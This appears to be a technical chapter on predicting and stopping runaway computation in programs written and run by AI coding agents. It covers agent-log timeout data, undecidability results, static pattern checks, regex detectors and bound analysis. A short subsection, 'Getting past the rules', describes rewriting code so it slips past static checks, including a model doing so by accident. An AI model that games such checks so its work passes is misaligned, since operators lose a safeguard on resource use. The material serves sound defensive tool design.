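Logs of agents at work give some idea of how often runaway computation occurs. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected three months of sessions from six developers building a commercial product with coding agents. The agents made 52,953 shell calls (commands sent to the operating system). The harness stopped 81 of them, or about one in 650, because they reached a time limit.

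Two annotators agreed that 27 of the 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for something else, such as a build or a background task's output file. Yang and colleagues don't give a cause for the other 54. If all 54 were runaway programs, the rate would be about 0.1%, or one call in 980.

That figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Some of the 54 may have been large builds or commands waiting for a password. But many shell calls run short commands such as `git` and involve no model-written program, so the rate per program could be higher than the rate per call. The count also leaves out programs that kept running past the time limit. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it moved a command to the background after 120 seconds and let it continue.

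Logs can also show a command as stopped when it is still running. In one run described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the result showed that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and held up the agent for 45 seconds.

Other sources give higher figures because they count different things. Yang and colleagues also examined public logs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Between 0.7% and 6.6% of calls had not returned when the harness recorded their state, and the share depended strongly on how the harness connected to the program. Many commands were waiting for an answer. Across three public collections, 1,345 calls had stopped at a question, 339 of them from a single tool that asks for confirmation before a download. A waiting command uses almost no processor time, but it reaches the time limit as a runaway program does.

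*CodeTracer* (2026) started from 7,936 agent runs and discarded 1,425 (18%) because they had timed out. The time limit applied to the agent's entire attempt at a task, so an agent could reach it by running many short commands and generating a lot of reasoning, without running a slow program.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 432,510 tool calls by 43 developers. Only about 4% of the calls lasted longer than a minute, but they took 85% of the total tool time, and some lasted for hours. The data include how long the calls took but not why, and the developers used the agents for research on computer systems, where an hour-long experiment may be exactly what the user wanted. For Claude Code, the durations run from the request to the result, so they may include time spent waiting for a person to approve the command.

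In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often runaway computation happens by accident. They gave coding agents ordinary tasks, such as completing a function, moving code to another file or running a test, and used a judge model to check the logs for excessive resource use. The judge flagged between 0% and 35.17% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and the kind of task.

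The label covers infinite loops, large files, and failed commands that an agent repeats without progress. GPT-5 had the highest figure, in a framework called Agno, on tasks that asked for a function. On the same tasks, it reached 1.00% and 4.83% in two other frameworks. Do and colleagues observe that Agno often reruns files after intermediate edits, so repetition probably explains much of the difference. Claude Code's figure was 0% on those tasks and 19% on tasks that asked it to run or test a function.

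The judge can also be wrong. It disagreed with human annotators in 6.5% of a sample of 200 cases, and 20 of the 30 reported rates are below 6.5%. A reported rate of 1% or 2% could consist largely of misjudged runs.

None of these studies isolates programs whose resource use exploded as the input grew. There seems to be no published rate for such accidents, per program or per task.

### Many runs per task

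A small risk per program adds up when an agent runs many programs. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted test runs in 7,745 public logs of agents repairing faults from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 in Mini-SWE-agent, a small agent, ran them 2.0 times per task, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands ran them 18.7 times.

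These figures cover only commands that start a test suite, not other scripts that the agents wrote and ran. Lin and colleagues divide the outcomes into success and failure, with failures making up 42% on average. They don't list timeouts separately, so a test run that hit a time limit would be counted as a failure, along with ordinary failed tests.

If each run has a 0.1% chance of being a runaway, the figure derived from the unexplained timeouts, the chance of at least one runaway in a task with 8.8 runs is 1 − 0.999^8.8, or about 0.9%. For a task with 18.7 runs, it is about 1.9%. Someone supervising a single agent would rarely notice a runaway, but an operator handling 100,000 tasks a day would see roughly 900 to 1,900 affected tasks daily.

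The runs are not independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. Zheng and colleagues found that agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with another. The longest series had 56 repeats. If the code under test contains a runaway loop, such an agent may hit the limit repeatedly within one task. Accidents would then affect fewer tasks than the estimate suggests, but waste more computation in each.

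For some work, an agent can avoid much of the risk by running less code. Lin and colleagues had three agents repair 200 faults with and without permission to run tests. Claude Code solved 64% of one set and 67% of the other when it ran tests, and 63% and 64% in roughly half the time when it didn't. Skipping execution wouldn't help a user who wants a number computed from a sales file, because the program's output is the answer.

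Static checks also raise more false alarms for each runaway program they catch when runaways are rare. If 100 of 100,000 programs are runaways, a check that catches all 100 but wrongly rejects 1% of the rest raises 999 false alarms, about ten for every runaway it stops. If 1,000 were runaways, the same check would raise 990 false alarms, about one for every runaway.

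## What can be known about running time in advance

Logicians proved in the middle of the twentieth century that no check can be right about every program. If one could, false alarms would not be a problem. Variations on their short proof show the limits of any method for predicting a program's running time.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever. Course slides from UC Davis illustrate this with two short Python functions. One counts the letter a in a text, and running it shows that it stops. The other advances only when the current character isn't c, so it gets stuck at the first c. Running it shows only that it hasn't finished yet, however long one waits.

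Suppose a programmer has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns the right answer: True if program `p` stops on input `x`, and False if it doesn't. The programmer can then write this:

```python
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

Here `q` uses `halts` to check whether `p` would stop when given itself as input, and then does the opposite. When `q` is run on itself, it loops forever if `halts(q, q)` returns True and stops at once if `halts(q, q)` returns False. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

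Stephen Kleene published this self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that Turing's paper contains neither the problem nor this proof. Turing did prove closely related results, including that no method can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol.

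It can be just as hard to tell whether a program will stop when it doesn't refer to itself. A few lines of Python can try all positive whole numbers a, b and c with every exponent n above 2, and stop if they find aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Fermat asserted in the 1630s that no such numbers exist, but mathematicians didn't prove it until the 1990s, so before then nobody could have known whether the program would stop.

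The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A container with 5 GiB has a finite number of possible states, and a program that returns to an earlier state without new input will repeat itself forever. In principle, a method could detect every endless loop by watching for a repeated state. But 5 GiB is about 43 billion bits, which allows 2 to the power of 43 billion states, and a program can pass through far too many of them before repeating one for this method to be practical.

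### Polynomial or exponential

For most accidents, it is useful to know how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time on inputs of size n is O(nᵏ) for some fixed k. The pair loop does, with k = 2, but the recursive Fibonacci function doesn't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs in polynomial time, even if all the programs under consideration are sure to finish.

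Take any program `M` and any input `w`, and build a new program from them:

```python
def P(items):
    n = len(items)
    if stops_within(M, w, n):
        for _ in range(2 ** n):
            pass
```

Unlike `halts`, `stops_within` can be written. It is an interpreter that runs `M` on `w` one step at a time and stops after at most n steps. `P` therefore always finishes, because it simulates at most n steps and then loops at most 2ⁿ times.

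If `M` never stops on `w`, then `stops_within` returns False for every n, so `P` only runs the simulation. This takes time roughly proportional to n, so `P` runs in polynomial time. If `M` stops after s steps, `P` makes 2ⁿ passes for every n from s upwards, so its running time eventually exceeds any polynomial.

So `P` runs in polynomial time exactly when `M` never stops on `w`. An algorithm that recognised polynomial-time programs could examine `P` to decide whether `M` stops on `w`. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do in general, so no algorithm that recognises polynomial-time programs exists.

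The construction also shows that trial runs can be badly misleading. If `M` stops after a million steps, `P` runs without trouble on a list of 999,999 items, but one more item adds 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ passes, a number with 301,030 digits.

In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. His proofs allow machines that run forever, but he notes that a slight modification would cover machines that always halt.

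Gajser credits the idea to Emanuele Viola, who had answered *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, a question on a forum for theoretical computer scientists. Viola proved that even for machines known to run in polynomial time, no algorithm can decide whether the running time is O(nᵏ) for a given k. To see this for k = 1, replace `2 ** n` in the program above with `n ** 2`. `P` then takes quadratic time if `M` stops and linear time if it doesn't. This result is closer to everyday scripts, where replacing a loop over pairs with dictionary lookups often reduces the running time from quadratic to linear.

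These proofs need a program that can count steps while simulating another program. A weak enough machine can't do both, and some questions about its running time become decidable. Gajser shows this for Turing machines with a single tape, which must hold both the count and the simulation. An algorithm can check whether such a machine stays within Cn + D steps on inputs of length n, for given constants C and D, or within any other reasonable bound that grows more slowly than n log n. For bounds that grow at least as fast as n log n, the question is undecidable, apart from trivial cases. The decidable cases have little practical use, because a one-tape machine that fast can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is.

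### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result, now known as Rice's theorem. No algorithm can decide a semantic property for all programs, unless every program has the property or none does. A property is semantic if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input, including whether it gives any. For example, "returns 0 for every input" is a semantic property, but "contains a nested loop" isn't.

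The proof again starts from a program `M` and an input `w`. It uses a property that some program G has but a program that never returns anything lacks. (If the program that never returns anything has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.) It then constructs a new program that runs `M` on `w`, discards the result and behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when `M` stops on `w`, so an algorithm that could detect the property would solve the halting problem. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) contains a version of both theorems in which the proof checker Rocq has verified every step.

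Rice's theorem doesn't cover running time by itself, though people sometimes cite it as the reason nobody can predict running time. The plain and cached Fibonacci functions return the same number for every n, so they share every semantic property, but the plain one takes exponential time and the cached one takes linear time. "Runs in polynomial time" is therefore not a semantic property, which is why the construction with `P` was necessary. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, explain this gap and describe how Asperti closed it with a version of the theorem that accounts for the growth rate of a program's running time as well as its output.

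Rice's original theorem does apply to the question of whether some polynomial-time program computes the same results as a given script, because the answer depends only on those results. So if a check finds that a script is slow, no general method can determine whether the model could replace it with a fast one.

Any check that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add those programs to the check as a list of exceptions and have a perfect check, which is impossible. Baldan and colleagues prove a stronger result, that a check that flags every program with a certain growth rate also flags some programs of every other growth rate. A check that catches all exponential programs, for example, must raise false alarms about some linear ones.

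### Finishing within a set number of steps

The problem is usually narrower for a code-executing tool. The tool has one program, often one input file, and a budget, so the question is only whether this program will finish on this input within T steps. Theorists call this the bounded halting problem, and it is decidable by running the program for T steps and checking whether it has stopped.

That method costs as much as the run it is supposed to make unnecessary. A useful check would have to be much faster, and the argument against `halts` rules this out too once it includes a clock. Suppose `fast(p, x, T)` always determines correctly whether `p` stops on `x` within T steps, and never takes more than T/100 steps itself. Set T to a billion, which is 100 seconds at the reference speed:

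```python
def d(p):
    if fast(p, p, 10**9):
        while True:
            pass
```

Suppose we run `d` on itself. If `fast` returns True, `d` loops forever, so True was wrong. If `fast` returns False, `d` stops right afterwards, after about 10 million steps. That is well under the billion, so False was wrong too. `fast` can avoid this contradiction only by using nearly the whole billion steps on this question, so that `d` is already over the limit when it stops. A general method therefore can't guarantee an answer much sooner than running the program would.

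The argument is based on step counts for a checker and a program written in the same language. A checker written in C might still finish before a program written in Python, because Chen's matrix program ran 18 times as fast in C as in Python. But translating the program into C could bring a similar speedup without a checker.

According to the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns's *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (1965), programs can solve more problems when they have enough extra time. In the theorem's modern form for Turing machines, for every reasonable time limit f(n) there is a problem that some machine solves in O(f(n) log f(n)) steps but that no machine solves in time that grows more slowly than f(n). Some problems therefore need exponential time, whatever program is used.

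For Turing machines, the time hierarchy theorem doesn't show that multiplying the running time by a constant, such as 10 or 100, lets programs decide more problems. Versions of the theorem for models closer to real computers do. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) proved that multiplying the running time by 232 is enough in a simple programming language. Blass and Gurevich, in *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*, prove that some constant factor is also enough for random-access machines, which can reach any memory cell directly.

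The hierarchy theorem also shows how hard bounded halting is compared with other problems. Theorists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its input. A limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, and each extra digit allows a run ten times as long. Running the program for T steps therefore takes time exponential in the length of the input.

Schost (2024), in *CS 341*, a set of lecture slides, proves that bounded halting is complete for exponential time. This means that it belongs to the class of yes-or-no problems that programs can solve in exponential time, and that every other problem in the class translates into it quickly. The translation works as follows:

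1. Take a program that solves the other problem within t steps, where t = 2 to the power of c · nᵏ for some constants c and k.
2. Change the program so that it loops forever wherever it would have answered "no".
3. Ask whether the changed program stops within t steps. It does so exactly when the answer to the original problem is "yes".

Writing t in binary takes only about c · nᵏ digits, so the translation is fast. A polynomial-time method for bounded halting would therefore solve every problem in the class in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. *A decidable language that is not in P* (Hadzilacos, 2025) gives a one-page direct proof for the case where the limit is 2 to the power of the input's length. The proof applies a program to its own text, as `d` does.

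All of this assumes that the tool already has the input. A check made before the data arrive has to cover every file the program might receive, and there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible files of just 100 bytes. The question is still decidable, because one could run the program on each file in turn, but there are far too many files to do this in practice.

### Programs that a check can judge

These theorems rule out any method that is right about all programs, but they don't make any particular program unpredictable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes a similar caution about Rice's theorem. A loop that counts to a trillion takes 28 hours to run, but a check can calculate that time in far less than a second by reading the limit from the source and multiplying it by the time one pass takes. The number of calls that `fib(60)` makes can likewise be calculated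 from a formula, without running the function.

Small changes to a loop can determine whether there is a shortcut for predicting its behavior. *CROSSCHECK I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) gives an exact formula for the number of passes in loops that change each variable by a fixed amount per pass. If loops may also multiply variables together, no general method can calculate their final result, even if they use only whole numbers. Like most designers of such analyses, Dall'Olio then derives an upper bound instead of the exact running time.

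A method can also avoid the contradictions by answering "unknown". Suppose `check(p, x)` returns "stops", "runs forever" or "unknown", and its definite answers are always correct. A version of `q` can be written to loop forever if `check` returns "stops", and to stop otherwise. When `q` runs on itself, either definite answer would be wrong, so `check` has to return "unknown". `q` then stops immediately, so `check` has failed to approve a program that runs only slightly longer than `check` itself.

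A model asked for monthly sales figures is very unlikely to write such a program. A check may still fail on its scripts for more ordinary reasons, such as a library call with an unknown running time or a loop that ends when a result is accurate enough. The theorems don't predict how often that happens, so designers have to measure it on real scripts.

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, lets a tool answer "unknown." Its 2025 termination category had 2,328 tasks in the language C. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of language models on these tasks and describes the scoring. A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program always stops. It earns 1 point for correctly reporting that a program can run forever, if it also supplies a valid proof. "Unknown" scores 0. A tool loses 16 points for wrongly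 reporting that a program can run forever and 32 for wrongly reporting that it always stops.

With those scores, answering "always stops" scores higher on average than "unknown" only if the chance p of being right satisfies 2p > 32(1 − p), or p above about 94%. The scoring suits people who want to rely on a definite answer. But it ignores running time, so a tool earns the full 2 points for a correct "always stops" even if the program needs a thousand years to finish.

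### What to do with "unknown"

When a tool's check is inconclusive, the tool can reject the program, run it anyway, or have the model write in a narrower language that the check can always analyse.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 programs are runaways, as in the earlier example, and that a sound check approves 80% of the others, identifies half of the runaways and returns "unknown" for all remaining programs. The unknowns are then 19,980 programs that are safe to run and 50 runaways. The tool can reject them all and raise 19,980 false alarms, or run them all and miss 50 runaways.

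Which policy wastes less time depends mainly on whether anything else can stop a runaway. With a time limit of 60 seconds, the 50 misses waste at most 50 minutes. If the model takes only five seconds to rewrite its script after each false alarm, the 19,980 false alarms waste almost 28 hours, and some of the rewritten scripts may be rejected again. Without a time limit, a single miss can occupy a machine indefinitely, so rejecting every "unknown" may be the only safe policy.

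Restricting the language can guarantee that every program finishes, but it makes some programs harder for the model to write. One simple rule is that every loop must fix its number of passes before it starts, and that no function may call itself, directly or through others. Every program that follows this rule finishes, provided the built-in operations do too. But a script that refines an estimate until it is accurate enough breaks the rule, so the model has to rewrite it with a maximum number of passes. The new script may stop too early, or the model may choose a maximum that is far too high. Programs that follow the rule can also run for a long time. Three nested loops of 10,000 passes each take about 28 hours. The tool therefore still has to calculate the number of steps and compare it with the allowed limit, which is possible only if the language also limits how long each step can take.

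## Checking source code for costly patterns

The simplest static check searches a program for patterns that often accompany runaway computation, such as a loop inside a loop. A tool builder can write a first version in a few dozen lines of Python.

### Syntax trees and rules

A plain text search for `fib(` would also find it in comments and quoted strings. Checks therefore usually search a syntax tree, which represents the structure of a program without its layout. Python's *ast*, the documentation of a module in the standard library, describes how the function `parse()` produces such a tree from source code. Parsing doesn't run any of the program. The last line of the recursive Fibonacci function, `return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)`, becomes this tree, slightly shortened:

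```
Return
  BinOp (+)
    Call fib
      BinOp (-): n, 1
    Call fib
      BinOp (-): n, 2
```

A rule walks through the tree and looks for a particular arrangement of nodes. This one detects a function that calls itself at least twice:

```python
import ast

def calls_itself_twice(func):
    calls = [node for node in ast.walk(func)
             if isinstance(node, ast.Call)
             and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)
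             and node.func.id == func.name]
    return len(calls) >= 2
```

Three more rules are about as short:

- **Nested loops:** one loop contains another, and both run over the same input. Without the second condition the rule would raise more false alarms, but with it the rule misses a comparison of two different lists.
- **Permutations:** the program calls `permutations`, with or without `itertools.` in front.
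- **No visible exit:** a `while True` loop contains no `break`, `return` or `raise` that would leave it. A `break` in an inner loop ends only the inner loop, so the rule has to ignore it.

The exit rule raises a false alarm if the loop ends through an error thrown in a function it calls. It also misses the loop that subtracts 0.1 until the value equals exactly 0, because the loop's condition looks like an exit.

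### Six programs

The other three rules can be tried by hand on six small programs. Two are the plain and cached Fibonacci functions. The third measures the lengths of runs of equal items in a list:

```python
def runs(items):
    i, lengths = 0, []
    while i < len(items):
        start = i
        i += 1
        while i < len(items) and items[i] == items[start]:
            i += 1
        lengths.append(i - start)
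    return lengths
```

The fourth is the one-line search for shared names, `[name for name in names if name in others]`, where `others` is a list. The last two go through `permutations("ABCD")` and `permutations(stops)`, where the script reads `stops` from a file.

| Program | Rule that fires | Actual work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain `fib` | two self-calls | 5 trillion calls for n = 60 | caught |
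| `fib` with `@cache` | two self-calls | 119 calls for n = 60 | false alarm |
| `runs` | nested loops | n passes | false alarm |
| Search for shared names | none | up to n² comparisons | miss |
| `permutations("ABCD")` | permutations | 24 orders | false alarm |
| `permutations(stops)` | permutations | n! orders for n stops | cannot be told |

In `runs`, every pass through either loop raises `i` by one and nothing lowers it, so the two loops make n passes in total. In the search for shared names, the syntax tree contains one loop and a comparison. The comparison is `in`, which scans the whole list, but the tree represents it with the same kind of node as `==` or `<`.

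Even the correct alarm depends on the argument passed to the function, which the rule does not check. If the script calls `fib(20)`, the plain function finishes in 0.002 seconds and the alarm is false.

### Repairing the rules

A builder can fix each rule, but the fixes cause new errors. Suppose the recursion rule exempts functions with a cache. Python's `@lru_cache(maxsize=1)` keeps only the latest result. When `fib(n)` calls `fib(n - 2)`, the cache holds only `fib(n - 1)`, so the function makes as many calls as it would without a cache. With the exemption, the rule no longer catches this slow program.

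A rule that flags `in` inside a loop would catch the slow search for shared names, but it would also flag the fast version, in which `others` is a set, because the line looks the same in both.

The permutation rule could count the four letters in the source and calculate that they have 4! = 24 permutations. It can't do this for `stops` without the file.

The running time of these programs depends on values, such as the number of stops, and on library code, such as what `in` does with a list. The shape of the syntax tree includes neither, but it still gives some indication of running time. *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (2019) compared features of syntax trees with the known growth rates of programs. Quadratic programs most often had loops nested two deep. Linear programs and those that take n log n time, which is typical of sorting, both most often had a nesting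 depth of one, so depth could not separate them. Many of the samples also contained functions that the main program never called, so a check that scans the whole file would flag code that never runs.

### Cyclomatic complexity

Many code-checking tools report cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Despite its name, it doesn't measure running time. Thomas McCabe introduced it in 1976, and it helps testers decide how many cases to try. If a function's flow chart has N boxes and E arrows between them, its cyclomatic complexity is E − N + 2. For ordinary code, this equals the number of branching points, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one.

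A function with three loops in a row and a function with three nested loops both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. On a list of 10,000 items, the first makes 30,000 passes and takes 3 milliseconds, while the second takes about 28 hours. Their complexity is the same because each loop adds one arrow back to its start, however many times the program follows it. The Fibonacci function has a complexity of 2 with or without its cache. A function with 20 simple `if` statements in a row has a complexity of 21 but finishes in microseconds.

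A tool that rejected programs with high cyclomatic complexity would block long, branching scripts but let through most of the short runaway programs that models write by accident.

### Linters and security scanners

Linters are programs that check source code for likely errors and poor style. In *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the 1,551 rules of five popular Python linters into five categories: wrong syntax, wrong use of objects, contradictory logic, style and best practice. No category is devoted to running time, but best practice includes advice on speed, such as the linter Ruff's rule to empty a list with `clear()` rather than delete all its items with `del`. Ruff's cyclomatic complexity rule counts as style, and 10.4% of the projects that use Ruff switch it off.

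With its default rules, the linter Ruff took 5 to 129 milliseconds per project across 1,000 projects, while Pylint took up to 14 minutes. A code-executing tool could therefore run Ruff on every script without a noticeable delay.

Some linter rules target slow code. The PyPI page for *perflint*, an add-on for Pylint, lists rules against habits such as converting a list to a list again, or looking up a global variable on every pass of a loop. Most of the reductions in running time it quotes are between 10% and 40%, and the largest is 65%, which would still leave a 28-hour program running for about ten hours. No rule covers repeated recursion, pair loops or list searches. The closest rule warns about slicing `bytes` objects inside a loop, which can cause quadratic copying, but it does not apply to ordinary strings. The page warns that the add-on will probably raise many false alarms.

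Ruff has adopted some of these rules and restricted two of them to values it can infer to be lists. This change misses more cases in return for fewer false alarms, a tradeoff justified in SemanticDiff's *Expand PERF401 and PERF402 with type checks* on the grounds that the rules are only "nice-to-have". That suits a linter that advises programmers, but a check meant to stop runaway programs may need to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

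Static checks for other languages have similar gaps. *MOA* (2026) describes a system that measured running C and C++ programs and derived 13 patterns of wasteful memory use. The performance rules of Clang-Tidy, a widely used linter for those languages, covered only four of the 13, including building a string piece by piece in a loop.

A narrower check can do much better. Olivo, Dillig and Lin, in *Static Detection of Asymptotic Performance Bugs in Collection Traversals*, present CLARITY, a tool that finds Java programs that repeatedly go through an unchanged collection, as the search for shared names does. In 1.6 million lines of code, CLARITY found 92 such faults, 72 of them new, and raised only 5 false alarms, so about 95% of its reports were right. Java helps here because its programs declare the types of their variables, which Python programs usually don't. Nobody knows how many faults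 CLARITY missed, because there is no complete list of the faults in that code.

Researchers have measured how often general security scanners miss vulnerabilities, but not how often static checks miss running-time problems. *PyFlow* (2026) compares nine tools on 108 known vulnerabilities in Python projects. Two established scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, had a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 72.3% and 65.7%. The highest recall (the share of real faults that raise an alarm) was 48.1%, so every tool missed more than half of the vulnerabilities. The established tools ran with their default settings, and a specialist might get better results from them.

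ShadowProbe's initial pattern search gives a rough idea of how precise static checks for running time are. It selected 281 functions in Python's email package, and Xie and colleagues found that 69 of them were slow on some inputs, a precision of about 25%. That is acceptable for a first filter before a test, but a tool that blocked all 281 would be wrong about three times out of four.

### Detectors of slow regular expressions

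The best-studied checks look for regular expressions that can backtrack for an exponential or quadratic number of steps. This is easier than checking Python code because a simple regular expression has no variables and calls no library, so the pattern and the matching method together determine its worst case.

Early rules relied on the shape of a regular expression, for example flagging any repetition inside another. Hassan, Aamir and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools through Anti-Patterns*, show that such rules can raise false alarms and miss real problems. The repetition rule wrongly flags `(b*c)*`, where every group must end in a c, so a text can be divided into groups in only one way. The early rules also miss `(a|b)*(ab)*`, in which either half can match "abab". Hassan and colleagues' own rules check whether neighbouring or nested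 parts can match the same text, and a program calculates the overlap.

On 209,188 real patterns, the early rules had a precision of 50% and a recall of 87%, while the new rules reached 100% and 99%. These are excellent results for a static check, but they measure agreement with a reference tool that is also static. That tool tests whether a pattern can match the same text in an unlimited number of ways. Slow matching requires both this property and an input on which the match fails. Hassan and colleagues started with 537,806 patterns but left out more than half because the reference tool could not handle them.

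The early rules would also be less precise where dangerous patterns are rarer. About 15% of the patterns in the test had the dangerous property, and the rules wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. An earlier survey of Python packages found that only about 1% of patterns were vulnerable. If the rules had the same error rates there, only about one alarm in 19 would be right.

Backreferences, which require a repeat of text matched earlier, make patterns harder to analyse. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) shows that some such patterns take more than linear time even though existing detectors classify them as linear.

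Tools that detect slow regular expressions often disagree. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them on about 3,500 patterns. Some analyse only the pattern, and others also test inputs. Together the tools flagged 1,411 patterns, but 1,051 of these were flagged by only one tool, and just 5 by all five. On the 2,853 patterns from a public library, Saferegex flagged 608 and RAT flagged 74. Both missed a pattern behind a published vulnerability, although it contained a well-known fault that the other three tools detected.

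Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "slow". *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 35 papers, found thresholds from 100,000 to 10 billion steps, or from a hundredth of a second to 17 minutes at the reference speed. A tool builder would have to choose a threshold that fits the tool's time limit.

How long a regular expression takes to match depends on the engine as well as the pattern. Google's RE2 library and the engines of Go and Rust guarantee matching time that grows at most linearly with the input, so a warning about `(a+)+$` is a false alarm in a program that uses one of them. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that many other mainstream engines have added defences, though these don't always make matching linear. A detector must therefore take into account which engine, and sometimes which version, will run the pattern.

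### Getting past the rules

Most of these measurements use code that was not written to evade a check. An attacker can write the same computation in unlimited ways and, if the rules are public, test versions in private until one passes. Python programs can also create and run new code as they execute, and that code is not in the tree the check examined.

A builder can add a rule for each newly discovered trick, but can't close every gap without blocking harmless programs. Baldan and colleagues proved that a check that flags every exponential-time program also flags some linear-time ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, therefore recommends static analysis of model-written code as one of several layers, alongside limits on processor use, memory and running time.

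A model may also get past a rule by accident. If the tool rejects a script that compares two lists with the message "nested loops", the model may replace the inner loop with Python's `in` operator. The new script passes the check but still takes quadratic time if `in` searches a list. A message that suggests a repair, such as storing the second list as a set, is more likely to produce a faster program.

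## Deriving an upper bound from the code

A pattern check can find two nested loops, but it can't determine whether together they make n passes or n². A bound analyser tries to derive an upper bound on the program's step count, and reports when it finds none.

### One loop

The calculation starts from a quantity that falls on every pass:

```python
i = 0
while i < n:
    i += 2
```

Here that quantity is n − i. The loop's condition requires i < n, so n − i is positive whenever a pass begins. It starts at n and each pass lowers it by 2, so the loop makes at most n/2 passes, rounded up.

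An expression like n − i is a ranking function for the loop. A ranking function must be above zero at the start of every pass, and every pass must lower it by at least some fixed amount. The number of passes is then at most its starting value divided by that amount, rounded up. In the loop that subtracts 0.1 until a value equals exactly 0, the value falls on every pass but is not a ranking function, because the loop carries on after the value drops below zero.

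Robert Floyd used ranking functions in 1967 to prove that programs stop. Analysers now search for them automatically, usually among linear expressions. For the loop above, an analyser would look for numbers a, b and c that make V = a·n + b·i + c a ranking function. Each pass raises i by 2, which changes V by 2b, so b must be negative. V must also be positive whenever n − i is. The choice a = 1, b = −1, c = 0 satisfies both conditions. For loops with more variables, the method Dall'Olio describes turns the conditions into linear constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver.

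A linear ranking function can give a very loose bound. A loop that halves n until it reaches 1 makes about log₂ n passes, but the ranking function V = n only shows that it makes at most n. Some analysers have separate rules for such loops.

### A loop inside a loop

The pair loop looks like this when written with explicit counters:

```python
i = 0
while i < n:
    j = i + 1
    while j < n:
        compare(i, j)
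        j += 1
    i += 1
```

Suppose that n is at least 1 and that each line costs one step every time it runs, including each test of a loop's condition. An analyser works from the inside out:

1. The inner loop lowers n − j by 1 on every pass. This quantity starts at n − i − 1, which is at most n − 1 because i is never negative. The inner loop therefore makes at most n − 1 passes.
2. Each inner pass costs 3 steps, and the test that ends the loop costs one more. The whole inner loop costs at most 3(n − 1) + 1 = 3n − 2 steps.
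3. The body of the outer loop consists of the inner loop and two assignments, so it costs at most 3n steps.
4. The outer loop lowers n − i by 1 on every pass, starting from n, so it makes at most n passes. With its test, each pass costs at most 3n + 1 steps. Adding the first line and the last test gives n(3n + 1) + 2 = 3n² + n + 2.

If a loop contains an `if` statement, the analyser charges for the test and the more expensive branch.

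The calculation needs the fact that i is never negative. Facts that hold before every pass are called invariants, and an analyser has to find them as well as the ranking functions. It may also need to know how large a variable can become:

```python
x = 1
for _ in range(n):
    x *= 2
for _ in range(x):
    work()
```

The first loop makes n passes and leaves x at 2ⁿ, so the second makes 2ⁿ passes. For n = 40, those take about 31 hours. Lommen, Meyer and Giesl (2026), in *KoAT*, describe an analyser that handles such dependencies. It bounds the running time of one part of the program, uses that result to bound the size of the variables, and uses those size bounds to bound the running time of the next part.

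### Adding up over a whole run

For n = 1,000, the bound on the pair loop is 3,001,002 steps, but the program takes only 1,502,502. The bound is too high because it includes n − 1 inner passes for every outer pass, although the inner loop makes fewer passes as i rises. An analyser can instead add up the actual numbers of inner passes, which gives exactly n(n − 1)/2 for the pair loop. Dall'Olio proves a rule for sums of this kind.

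A factor of two rarely matters, but multiplication can overestimate by much more. This loop finds items that no later item exceeds:

```python
stack = []
for item in items:
    while stack and stack[-1] < item:
        stack.pop()
    stack.append(item)
```

For m items, the outer loop makes m passes and each run of the inner loop makes at most m − 1, so multiplying gives a bound of roughly m² passes. But each inner pass removes an item from the stack, and the program adds each item only once, so the inner loop makes at most m passes over the whole run. Together, the two loops make at most 2m passes. For 100,000 items, the first bound gives a running time of about 17 minutes, and the second gives 0.02 seconds. A tool with a one-minute limit would reject the program if it used the first bound but run it if it used the second.

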